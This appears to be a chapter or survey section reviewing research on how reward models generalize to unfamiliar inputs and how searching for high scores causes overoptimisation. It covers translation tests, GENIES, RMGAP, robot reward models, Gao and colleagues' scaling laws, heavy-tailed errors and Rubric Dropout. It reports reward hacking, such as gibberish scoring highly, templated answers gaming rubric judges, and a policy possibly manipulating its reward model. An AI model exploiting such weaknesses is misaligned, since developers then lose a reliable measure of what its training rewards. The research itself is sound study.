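To test a reward model on unfamiliar inputs, researchers collect pairs of outcomes that differ from the rated ones in a specific way and whose correct ranking is known. They then count how often the model gives the better outcome the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. These tests use a fixed sample, so they don't measure the errors that a policy could find by searching for high scores.

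### Changing the prompt or the response

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed prompts and responses separately to see which change lowers accuracy more. They used a reward model trained on OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

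LeVine and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A reward model's confidence in a comparison is the Bradley-Terry probability it assigns to the response it prefers. If the model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence are correct. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the predictions into ten groups by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its size. For example, if half of a model's predictions have 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half have 60% for both, the calibration error is 5%.

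| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the summaries reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the posts. It also worsened calibration, while translating only the posts slightly improved it.

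The small effect of unfamiliar posts is only partly reassuring. In another experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. Even when the posts were completely random, accuracy dropped less than they expected. A reward model can't check whether a summary is faithful to a random post, so if it still does fairly well, it is probably relying on how the summary reads.

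Randomly changing words in the summaries had a less regular effect. Changing a few words reduced the model's accuracy more than its confidence, so it was overconfident. Changing many words reduced its confidence too, and it became better calibrated than it was on unaltered summaries. Results for translated summaries were similar to those for summaries with about 15% of their words changed, which is in the overconfident range. The model's confidence was therefore most misleading for responses that were only somewhat unfamiliar.

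A drift towards a constant score, as in Kang and colleagues' experiments, would produce low confidence on very strange responses, because two responses with similar scores give a confidence near 50%. However, LeVine and colleagues note that people's original preferences may no longer apply once the summaries are badly scrambled. They also tested only one reward model on one dataset.

### Two kinds of reward model from the same ratings

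Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with scores derived from direct preference optimisation (DPO). Although DPO has no separate reward model, the policy it trains implies a score for any response:

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

As before, π is the trained policy and π₀ is the model it started from, so a response scores well if training made it more likely. With β at 0.03, the value Lin and colleagues used, a response that became ten times more likely scores about 0.07. Some developers use these implicit scores to label new pairs of responses for further training.

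Lin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one preference dataset, then tested it on unseen pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds did about equally well on the familiar data, where the ordinary model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, it was more accurate in over 90% of them. Across the unfamiliar settings, the implicit model's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% in the worst case.

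Mixed datasets change the prompts and the responses together, so Lin and colleagues also ran two controlled tests. In one, the models trained on ratings of Reddit summaries and then scored summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts stayed the same, but versions of Llama 3 wrote the responses and GPT-4 supplied the preferences. The ordinary reward model did better in both. Its labels also produced a better policy. After two further rounds of DPO, the policy trained on its labels beat GPT-4's answers 13.9% of the time, compared with 11.1% for the policy trained on the other model's labels.

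The two kinds of model predicted familiar preferences about equally well, so accuracy on familiar data did not reveal how they would differ on unfamiliar inputs. This is an example of what D'Amour and colleagues described as underspecification, because the ratings did not settle how to score unfamiliar inputs and the result depended on the model's design. The two kinds may differ because an implicit score depends on the network's ability to generate text, and some researchers think writing preferred responses is harder to learn than recognising them.

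### What a reward model learns instead of the instruction

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) presents the most varied of the early tests, a set of 69 distribution shifts in eight categories. In each shift, a reward model learns from one kind of instruction and then judges responses to another. The main experiments used LLaMA-30B, a Meta language model with 30 billion parameters. The table gives one example from each category.

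| Category | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Python programming | US history |
| Quality | Programs with one bug or with four or more | Better programs |
| Difficulty | Easy pattern puzzles | Hard pattern puzzles |
| Similarity to internet text | Normal Python | Python with altered syntax |
| Encoding | English | Spanish |
| Context | Mathematics questions | Fiction with a character who is good at mathematics |
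| Unwanted personas | General instructions | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying |
| Misleading cues | Pairs in which the better response is shorter | Pairs in which the better response is longer |

The first six categories make the test very different from the training data. The other two probe for particular mistakes.

Results in the first six categories were often good. A reward model trained on Python problems was 84% accurate on US history. Clymer and colleagues also compared each result with the level the same language model could reach after training on up to 650 examples from the test subject. The Python model reached 87% of that level on history and 96% on Python with altered syntax. Taken alone, these results suggest that the model may have learned a general concept of following instructions, as Leike and colleagues hoped.

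One probe, simplified here, is a request to name an animal that barks without using capitals, even though answering in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored the answer in capitals higher. They also scored accurate answers higher when the instruction was explicitly to give inaccurate ones, and gave higher scores to responses containing common human misconceptions and reasoning errors.

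Clymer and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to favour a persona that resembles internet text. In ordinary training data, a response that follows the instruction is usually also what an agreeable, helpful person would write, so the ratings are consistent with rewarding either one. The two criteria give different scores when the prompt includes an offer of $100 to write in capitals, which a person might well accept.

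A comparison with a much simpler rule supports this interpretation. The rule uses no ratings and always chooses the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to the language model. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples but chose the correct response only 66% of the time on average. Across the 69 shifts, the reward model's accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the rule's.

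The reason the two make similar mistakes is less clear. The reward model may have learned from the ratings to prefer predictable text. If so, the mistakes should have overlapped most where that preference worked best on the training examples, but that relationship was weak (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest that training more readily picks up features that are common in the original text, such as helpfulness and agreeableness, although they consider their evidence for this weak.

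After training on a few hundred examples from the test subject, the same network was close to 100% accurate on most of the shifts, so its mistakes were not due to a lack of ability. This supports the view that a pretrained network has useful concepts, or can easily form them, but that the original ratings had not led it to use the right ones. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that in some cases the extra examples may have taught the network something new.

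Across the tested range of 3 to 30 billion parameters, larger reward models were more accurate in the first six categories but not, on average, on the probes. They also shared more of their mistakes with the perplexity rule. These models date from 2023, and much larger networks trained on better data might do better on the probes.

### What the interpretability methods recovered

Clymer and colleagues then tried to find the right concept inside the network. They chose 15 difficult shifts for a benchmark called GENIES and compared standard fine-tuning with methods that use the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. One of these methods, Mass Mean Shift, finds the direction that separates the average activations for good responses from those for bad ones, and scores a new response by how closely its activations align with that direction. Other methods look for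 a direction that represents truth using contrast pairs, which are two versions of the same text, one ending with "yes" and the other with "no".

The table shows each method's accuracy without a shift, followed by its improvement over the perplexity rule under the 15 shifts. The improvement is a percentage of what the network could achieve, and the most any method could gain is about 48%.

| Method | Accuracy without a shift | Improvement under the shifts |
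|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 86% | 12% |
| Contrastive Representation Arithmetic, which uses contrast pairs | 85% | 9% |
| Contrast Consistent Search, which uses contrast pairs | 53% | 4% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 94% | 4% |
| Prompt tuning, which adjusts only an added prompt | 84% | −1% |

Mass Mean Shift achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement, compared with a twelfth for fine-tuning, and was better calibrated. But it did no better than chance, or only slightly better, on 6 of the 15 shifts, and Clymer and colleagues conclude that the direction it finds often has little to do with following instructions. No method was consistently best across the shifts.

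Clymer and colleagues picked these shifts partly because fine-tuning did poorly on them, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to fine-tuning. Across all the shifts in the first six categories, fine-tuning and Mass Mean Shift both improved on the perplexity rule by 7%. On the probes, fine-tuning improved on it by 9% and Mass Mean Shift by 14%. The interpretability methods therefore seem to help most when the ratings support two lessons that later conflict, and even then they leave most of the problem unsolved.

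### From easy cases to hard ones

A reward model would be especially useful if it could learn from cases people can judge reliably and then judge cases they can't. Six of Clymer and colleagues' shifts test a version of this by training on easy instructions and testing on hard ones, where difficulty reflects how many English-speaking people could evaluate the responses. Another three shifts go from poor responses in training to better ones in testing. In one of these, the training pairs contrast a program with one bug with a program with at least four, and the test uses better programs.

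A reward model trained on easy pattern puzzles was 75% accurate on much harder ones. This is well above chance and suggests that the model had learned something about the patterns that did not depend on their difficulty. But the results varied by subject. The benchmark's 15 difficult shifts between training and test data include those from easy to hard general instructions, from easy to hard programming, and from poor to good responses to general instructions.

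Accuracy also fell in Bai and colleagues' tests as the answers got better, but some of that decline could come from crowdworkers labelling good answers less consistently. Clymer and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing clearly good responses with clearly bad ones.

The clean labels also make their test easier than the real task in one respect. Evaluators near the limits of their competence make mistakes, as they did in Wen and colleagues' study, and a reward model might learn those mistakes along with the correct judgments. A network trained on correct ratings of easy puzzles only has to generalize to harder ones, so its success doesn't show that a reward model can become more accurate than the people whose ratings trained it.

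### Unfamiliar preferences

More recent reward models also have trouble judging how well ordinary responses meet a user's particular needs, which is another kind of unfamiliarity. Each test item in *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains four responses to the same request, written by language models in styles that differ widely in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model then writes a separate prompt that the response answers best.

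One benchmark item has two prompts about the meaning of "armed robbery" and two responses. The short, highly formal response is correct for the prompt asking for a precise legal definition, and the long, casual one is correct for the prompt asking for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A reward model that always prefers formal writing will get the first prompt right and the second wrong. The benchmark has 1,097 such items from chat, writing, reasoning and safety, with each prompt phrased three ways.

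Zhou and Li tested 24 model configurations with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model that outputs a single number, was the most accurate at choosing the better of two responses, at 69.97%. The highest score on the best-of-n test, which requires picking the best of four responses, was 49.27%, compared with 25% for guessing. If a model had a 70% chance of ranking the right response above each of the other three and its errors were independent, it would pick the right one only about 34% of the time, so the errors must cluster on certain prompts.

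The table shows some of the results in percent. A model is consistent on an item if it ranks the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt.

| Model | Correct pairs | Best of four | Consistent rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, single-number | 69.97 | 49.16 | 57.95 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted to rank all four | 69.77 | 49.27 | 16.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, prompted to rank all four | 67.83 | 46.75 | 10.08 |
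| Qwen2.5-7B, used as a verifier | 66.81 | 43.82 | 34.58 |

Qwen3-235B has almost thirty times as many parameters as the Skywork model but was no more accurate, and its rankings changed far more when the wording of a prompt changed. Wang and colleagues got better results from generative reward models when they trained both designs on the same ratings. Zhou and Li's generative judges were general-purpose language models instructed to act as judges, so their results don't overturn Wang and colleagues' findings.

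The disadvantage of implicit scores that Lin and colleagues found with DPO also appears in a newer test. A version of Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B trained as a reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, while a version trained with DPO ranked 55.4% correctly.

The Skywork model did worst on reasoning, at 65.9%, compared with 73.1% on chat. The mathematical answers in the benchmark are all correct and differ only in style, so the score doesn't measure whether the model can recognise correct mathematics. Zhou and Li think derivations leave less room for style, which makes the differences harder to detect.

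RMGAP tests whether reward models can adapt to unfamiliar preferences, but it provides little evidence about unprecedented outcomes. Both explanations of armed robbery, for example, are ordinary texts that a person can easily judge. Language models wrote all the prompts and responses and did most of the checking, although people inspected a random 20% of the items. Real users may express their preferences less clearly than a prompt written to match one response does.

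### Physical outcomes

Reward models for robots judge physical outcomes, usually from camera images. Many learn from labels that no person supplied, so their results are better evidence about whether learned scores carry over to new outcomes than about whether human judgments do.

*Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network on labels from 24 simulated robot tasks. These tasks come with hand-written reward functions that can use exact positions. The network learned to rank situations in the same order as these functions, using only two camera images and a description of the goal. It used image features from DINOv3, a pretrained vision model. Rewording the goal reduced its accuracy at ranking pairs of situations by only 0.2 percentage points.

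Krack and colleagues tested the model on an unfamiliar task by training it on opening a drawer but not on closing one. Accuracy on pairs fell from 93% to 51%, about the same as guessing. They attribute this to the simulator's rewards, which rise gradually as the drawer opens but are mostly all-or-nothing when it closes. When the robot moved at random, the true reward for closing the drawer was almost always zero, but the model's predictions kept changing.

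This explanation is only partly convincing. Krack and colleagues define accuracy on pairs to exclude situations with nearly equal rewards, and if they used that definition here, long stretches of zero reward would not count against the model. The results were better, though, when the robot was competently closing the drawer. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, fell from 0.94 to 0.72. Without ties, 0.72 means that about 86% of pairs are in the right order. The model had evidently learned something about drawers that applied to both tasks, but its scores were much less reliable for the aimless behaviour typical of an untrained robot.

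In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took labels from the order of frames in videos of robots and people performing tasks. A frame halfway through a video gets a progress label of 0.5, and the last frame gets 1. Using data from 24 sources, they trained separate versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, to estimate progress, compare two frames and recognise completion.

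Training modestly improved the progress model's estimates on new examples, reducing the average error from 0.378 to 0.302 and raising the share within 0.2 of the label from 42% to 51%. The labels take eleven values from 0 to 1. If the test frames are spread evenly over these values, as the training frames are, always answering 0.5 would give a lower average error than the trained model, 0.273, but would come within 0.2 of the label less often, 45% of the time. Training hardly changed the completion model's accuracy, which was 69.2% before and 69.4% after.

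The progress model did better when Wu and colleagues compared its scores with the simulator's own signals on 80 recorded attempts at tasks outside the training data. The same model ranked 80.1% of pairs correctly on attempts by the original policy and 93.4% on attempts by a policy that had gone through further reinforcement learning. The improved policy reached successful and nearly successful states more often, and these were apparently easier to rank. A reward model's measured accuracy can therefore change considerably when only the behaviour it scores changes.

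Frame order is also an unreliable guide to success, because later frames can show a robot failing. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested this with 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. People marked, frame by frame, when each part of a task was completed or undone, and a program turned these marks into a reference score that falls when a robot loses progress. Robot reward models usually learn from successful demonstrations and artificial failures, so natural failures are a realistic kind of unfamiliar outcome.

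The 27 evaluators in the study were fairly good at judging whole attempts. For each of three evaluators, including GPT-6.1 Sol, the attempt with the highest final score was the most complete one for its task at least three quarters of the time. A random choice was the most complete fewer than half the time. For three evaluators, again including GPT-6.1 Sol, the top-scoring tenth of attempts contained about twice the usual share of complete successes, enough to help in choosing training data.

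They were much worse at detecting drops in progress. Given two images from a video, GPT-6.1 Sol detected 35.5% of the drops, and 32.6% of those it reported were real. Given the whole sequence, it detected only 24.4%, but 73.6% of those it reported were real. One specialised model, RoboReward-4B, detected 4.4%. In one video, a robot knocks over a shelf while putting books back. Five of nine evaluators lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two of the others finished with higher scores than before.

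General-purpose models detected dropped objects much more often than objects put in the wrong place. A drop looks like a setback, but an object placed neatly on the wrong plate looks like progress unless the viewer checks the instruction. Some specialised models responded more often to wrong placements, but none detected more than half of them. Liang and colleagues conclude that the scores follow apparent progress more closely than the task's requirements. Clymer and colleagues found a similar result for text, where reward models favoured responses that looked like good answers over those that followed the instruction.

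A common measure would have hidden the problem because it checks whether scores rise over time in successful videos. A model that ignored the images and simply raised its score as time passed would get a perfect result. The progress model from Wu and colleagues' project also looks weaker in this study than in their own tests, since it gave the same score before and after about three quarters of the changes in the task.

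Liang and colleagues also tested the evaluators with the important part of the scene hidden from the camera. Nearly every evaluator became less accurate, and none had an option to mark the evidence as insufficient. When the view contained no evidence about the task, most evaluators that compared two images still indicated progress.

### Tests that people can mark

Each of these tests requires a person or program to supply the right answer, so researchers have to leave out many of the cases where a reward model would be most useful. Krack and colleagues ran their model on a real robot but could not calculate the model's accuracy, because there was no true reward to compare its output with. Liang and colleagues excluded any effect that could not be established from any of the cameras. Zhou and Li used only mathematics and programming answers that a computer could verify.

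A reward model that disagrees with a test label may not be wrong, because some labels are doubtful. In one of Clymer and colleagues' tasks, the model chooses between two comments from a Reddit forum where people try to change one another's views, and the comment with more upvotes counts as correct. An undergraduate who checked a sample of these labels agreed with 61% of them, compared with an average of 94% across seven datasets.

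Clymer and colleagues propose testing by analogy, because nobody can directly measure accuracy on outcomes that people can't evaluate. Just as engineers test aircraft parts in wind tunnels before trusting them in flight, developers could check whether a method works across many smaller shifts, such as from school mathematics to university mathematics. Failure on such a shift is good evidence against a method, but success is weaker evidence for it, because the step to problems nobody can solve may differ from the steps researchers could test.

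That step may differ in an important way. Clymer and colleagues point out that a language model could do well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgment. Suppose one reward model has learned what a well-informed person would approve of and another has learned what is actually good. Both will get the same score on any test that well-informed people can mark correctly. They differ only where those people are wrong, and nobody can write a correct answer key for those cases in advance.

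A few tasks avoid this problem. Clymer and colleagues suggest predicting the next word of a text, which language models already do better than people and which can be checked against the text itself. A proof checker such as Lean could similarly verify some mathematics, but it can't determine whether a theorem was worth proving.

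## What happens when a system searches for high scores

An accuracy test measures how often a reward model errs on a fixed sample, but best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning make errors that inflate scores more common.

### Mistakes found by chance and by search

In the earlier example, a policy writes a kind of bad response once in 1,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it above everything else. If the reward model ranks all other responses correctly, it is still 99.8% accurate on random pairs, and a user who receives one random response has a 0.1% chance of getting the bad kind. Best-of-n selects the bad kind whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n, or 1.6% for 16 samples, 6.2% for 64 and 63% for 1,000.

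When a reward model gives a bad response a high score, reinforcement learning can amplify the mistake, because each high score makes the response more likely to appear and earn a high score again.

A reward model can also score random nonsense sensibly and still have serious faults that only a search reveals. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model ranked first on a public benchmark. Its average score was −3.42 for random text, 17.48 for good reference answers, and at least 33.64 for nonsense found by searching for high scores.

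### Selecting on noise

Even among familiar outcomes, the scores of responses found by search tend to be too high. Suppose a response's score is its true value plus random noise, and that value and noise are independent and follow bell curves centred on 0 with the same variance. A response with a score of 4 then has an expected value of only 2. An even split between value and noise is the most likely explanation for the score, because large values and large noise are both rare. If both variances are 1, a value of 2 with noise of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a value of 4 with no noise.

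Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a general formula. When value and noise both average 0, it is

expected value = score × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the true value and N is the variance of the noise. If the noise has three times the variance of the value, a score of 4 implies an expected value of 1. If it has a quarter of the variance, the expected value is 3.2.

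Under this formula, a higher score always implies a higher expected value. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 16 responses has an average score of about 2.5 and an average value of 1.25, while the best of 1,000 averages 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and value widens, but the extra search still improves the result. So if average value falls while the score rises, this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

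### Moving beyond the rated outcomes

Quality can fall when the search leaves the range that evaluators rated. Gao and colleagues use the example of length. Suppose evaluators rated answers of up to 300 words, and within that range each extra 100 words made an answer one point better. The reward model learns this rule exactly, but beyond 300 words each extra 100 words makes an answer one point worse. A 300-word answer scores 3 and is worth 3. A 600-word answer scores 6 but is worth 0, and an 800-word answer scores 8 but is worth −2. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers when a short one would have been better.

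*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), notes that a reward model may also give the same score to a valid proof and an invented argument, in which case training favours whichever is easier to produce.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

Measuring overoptimisation with human evaluators requires many new ratings for every point on the curve, so Gao and colleagues had a large reward model stand in for people. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimised answers for a small model's score,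 the proxy reward, and used the gold model's score, the gold reward, to check whether the answers had improved.

They expressed the distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence, and set the average gold reward of the starting policy to 0. As d increased, the gold reward first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the results well:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

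reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

The constant α represents the initial gain, and β determines how strongly the gain reverses. For best-of-n with illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold reward is d − 0.2d². It peaks at d = 2.5, where the slope, 1 − 0.4d, is 0. The table also shows how many samples best-of-n would need to reach each distance.

| d | KL divergence | Samples needed | Gold reward |
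|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

With these values, a developer would run out of computing power long before best-of-n cancelled its own gains. Reinforcement learning is not limited in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. If α is 1 and β is 0.5 in the second formula, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when d is about 2.7 and returns to 0 when d is about 7.4. (This formula doesn't work for very small distances, where its slope becomes infinite.)

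Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then tested its predictions for up to 60,000. The predictions were accurate, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it.

Results vary a lot between questions, which the averages don't show. In one example, a small proxy model chose among sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 samples, it chose "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a higher proxy reward of 0.90 but a lower gold reward of −0.34. From 30,000, it chose an answer describing a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, so the gold reward is itself only an approximation of good judgment.

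### The effects of model size, data and distance

Larger proxy models were more robust. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training data at 90,000 comparisons, β decreased smoothly as the proxy model grew, and the peak gold reward rose. In the reinforcement learning formula, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy model size.

More comparisons also led to higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, although the relationship was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy models of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. Training on 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, and going through them four times reduced it to 0.684, but training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

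The larger policy did not exploit the proxy model more than the smaller one. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was about the same. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model could break the pattern.

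Reinforcement learning produced the same improvement, or the same damage, only at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n. A policy can change in ways that affect neither reward but still add to the divergence. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

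Adding a KL penalty during reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold reward, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in gold reward mainly to responses outside the proxy model's training data, and interprets α as reflecting selection on noise. The noise formula supports the first claim because, if its assumptions hold, selection on noise alone cannot make gold reward fall. But the researchers inferred the cause from the shape of the curves and did not separately measure how unfamiliar the later responses were to the proxy model.

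The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a rough estimate of the benefit of going back to evaluators. Developers could cover a distance d in k equal rounds, training a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward is βd log k higher than with one round. In the example with β = 0.5, using two rounds raises the gold reward at d = 2.7 from 1.36 to 2.30. Gao and colleagues had not tested these assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short.

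Gao and colleagues' setup also leaves out human error. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the curves don't include losses from evaluators who approve bad answers. The proxy and gold models both belonged to the GPT-3 family, and the researchers acknowledge that correlations between reward models might make the results less applicable to people.

### Later measurements

The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length, but correcting for length during training did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made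 it worse.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how the amount of training data affects the highest gold reward that optimization reaches. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxy models had 0.6 to 4 billion and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The researchers used best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples on new prompts and recorded the peak gold reward for each proxy. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57.1% for M itself. These results don't clearly separate √(log M) from log M, but both curves imply that each further gain requires many more comparisons.

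Their explanation starts from the fact that M comparisons can cover at most 2M different responses. In their theory, a response that nobody has compared has only an average expected value, so the most a policy can do is find the best of the covered responses that suit the prompt. This gives a limit:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true values, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. If σ is 1, p is 1% and M is 300,000, the logarithm is about 8.7. The limit reaches 4.2 when K equals that logarithm, and increasing K further does not raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7.

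The theory assumes that the value of one response provides no information about the value of another, so it excludes the kind of generalisation that defenders of reward models rely on. Its good fit doesn't show that real reward models lack this generalisation. Aouad and colleagues also used no human labels, and they approximated the effect of reinforcement learning by reweighting responses they had already sampled instead of training a policy with it.

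### When a KL penalty fails

A KL penalty limits how far a policy moves. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can completely fail to limit the damage from a faulty score if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. Extreme values are rare but not extremely rare, as with large gains and losses in financial markets. For example, a starting policy has a heavy tail if the chance that a response scores above t is 1/t², and a light tail if that chance is e^(−t). Raising the total probability of responses scoring above t to 10/t, while keeping the relative probabilities above and below t the same, increases the average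 score by about 10 points or more for both policies, but the KL divergence is very different.

| Threshold t | New share of responses above t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.001 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can keep the same gain while the KL divergence approaches 0, by producing rarer responses with more extreme scores. No fixed penalty strength can prevent this. In the second row, the policy behaves almost exactly as it did before in 99.99% of cases. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true value has a light tail, the average true value is no higher than the starting policy's, however high the score.

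Kwa and colleagues prove this result without assuming that errors are independent of true value, but they do assume that the score depends only on the finished text, which is normally true when a reward model scores a chatbot's response. More encouragingly, they also prove that weakening the KL penalty can raise the average true value without limit if error and true value are independent, both have light tails, and true value has no upper limit.

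The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad policies with a small KL divergence exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training is more likely to increase both the score and the KL divergence. They think training is more likely to find a bad policy when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust the penalty to keep it near a target, because the policy then has to raise its score without increasing the divergence further.

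One study tested two real reward models for heavy tails, the larger with 7 billion parameters. Scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chatbot roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests a light tail. The larger model's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to interpret. The study also searched for high-scoring strings, but the chatbot was so unlikely to produce the best one that using it 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A more powerful search might have found worse cases.

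Gao and colleagues' curves show overoptimisation despite these light tails. Kwa and colleagues think this is because the errors depend on the true value, since light-tailed errors that are independent of it should not cause overoptimisation. Suppose true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with values between −1 and 1. These errors follow a bell curve with the same average and a variance of 4. A response with a score of 8 is then almost certainly a mediocre one with a large error, because a true value of 8 is far less likely. More search raises the score, but the true value of the selected responses stays below 1. If the largest errors fell on bad responses instead, the true value would fall, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

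Developers can rule out the most extreme failure by putting an upper limit on scores. But this can create a new problem if real outcomes vary enormously. For example, a trading system with capped rewards and losses would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a huge one if both exceeded the cap.

### Overoptimising written criteria

Written criteria do not prevent this pattern either. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained policies on prompts that each had a rubric, or list of criteria. GPT-4o mini judged whether each response met each criterion, and the weighted share of criteria met was the reward, which served as the proxy. Every 20 steps, they also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply the criteria to the policy's answers on a separate benchmark, and treated its score as the gold standard.

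In the main medical experiment, a policy with 8 billion parameters answered difficult health questions that came with criteria written by physicians. The gold and proxy scores both rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. By step 600 the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 percentage points. On science questions the gold score fell further, from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%.

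The stronger judge can also be wrong. A constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rises, but a bias that changed along with the policy could. To check for this, Yang and colleagues examined the answers themselves. Late in training, many consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late answer in the science experiment reached the length limit. This kind of template satisfies a criterion such as "well-organized" on almost any question. The training judge's mistakes were also nearly all in the same direction, since it often accepted criteria that the stronger judge rejected but rarely did the reverse.

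Their remedy, Rubric Dropout, removes randomly chosen criteria at each training step. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same reduced list, so their rewards remain comparable. A template that satisfies one criterion earns nothing for it on steps that omit that criterion, and Yang and colleagues think this makes a broadly good answer the more dependable way to score well. The table gives gold scores in percent for the policies with 8 billion parameters.

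| Questions | Criteria removed | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The remedy slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak without the remedy and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. Results for smaller policies were less consistent, and in the medical experiment, removing 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none. Each result comes from a single training run.

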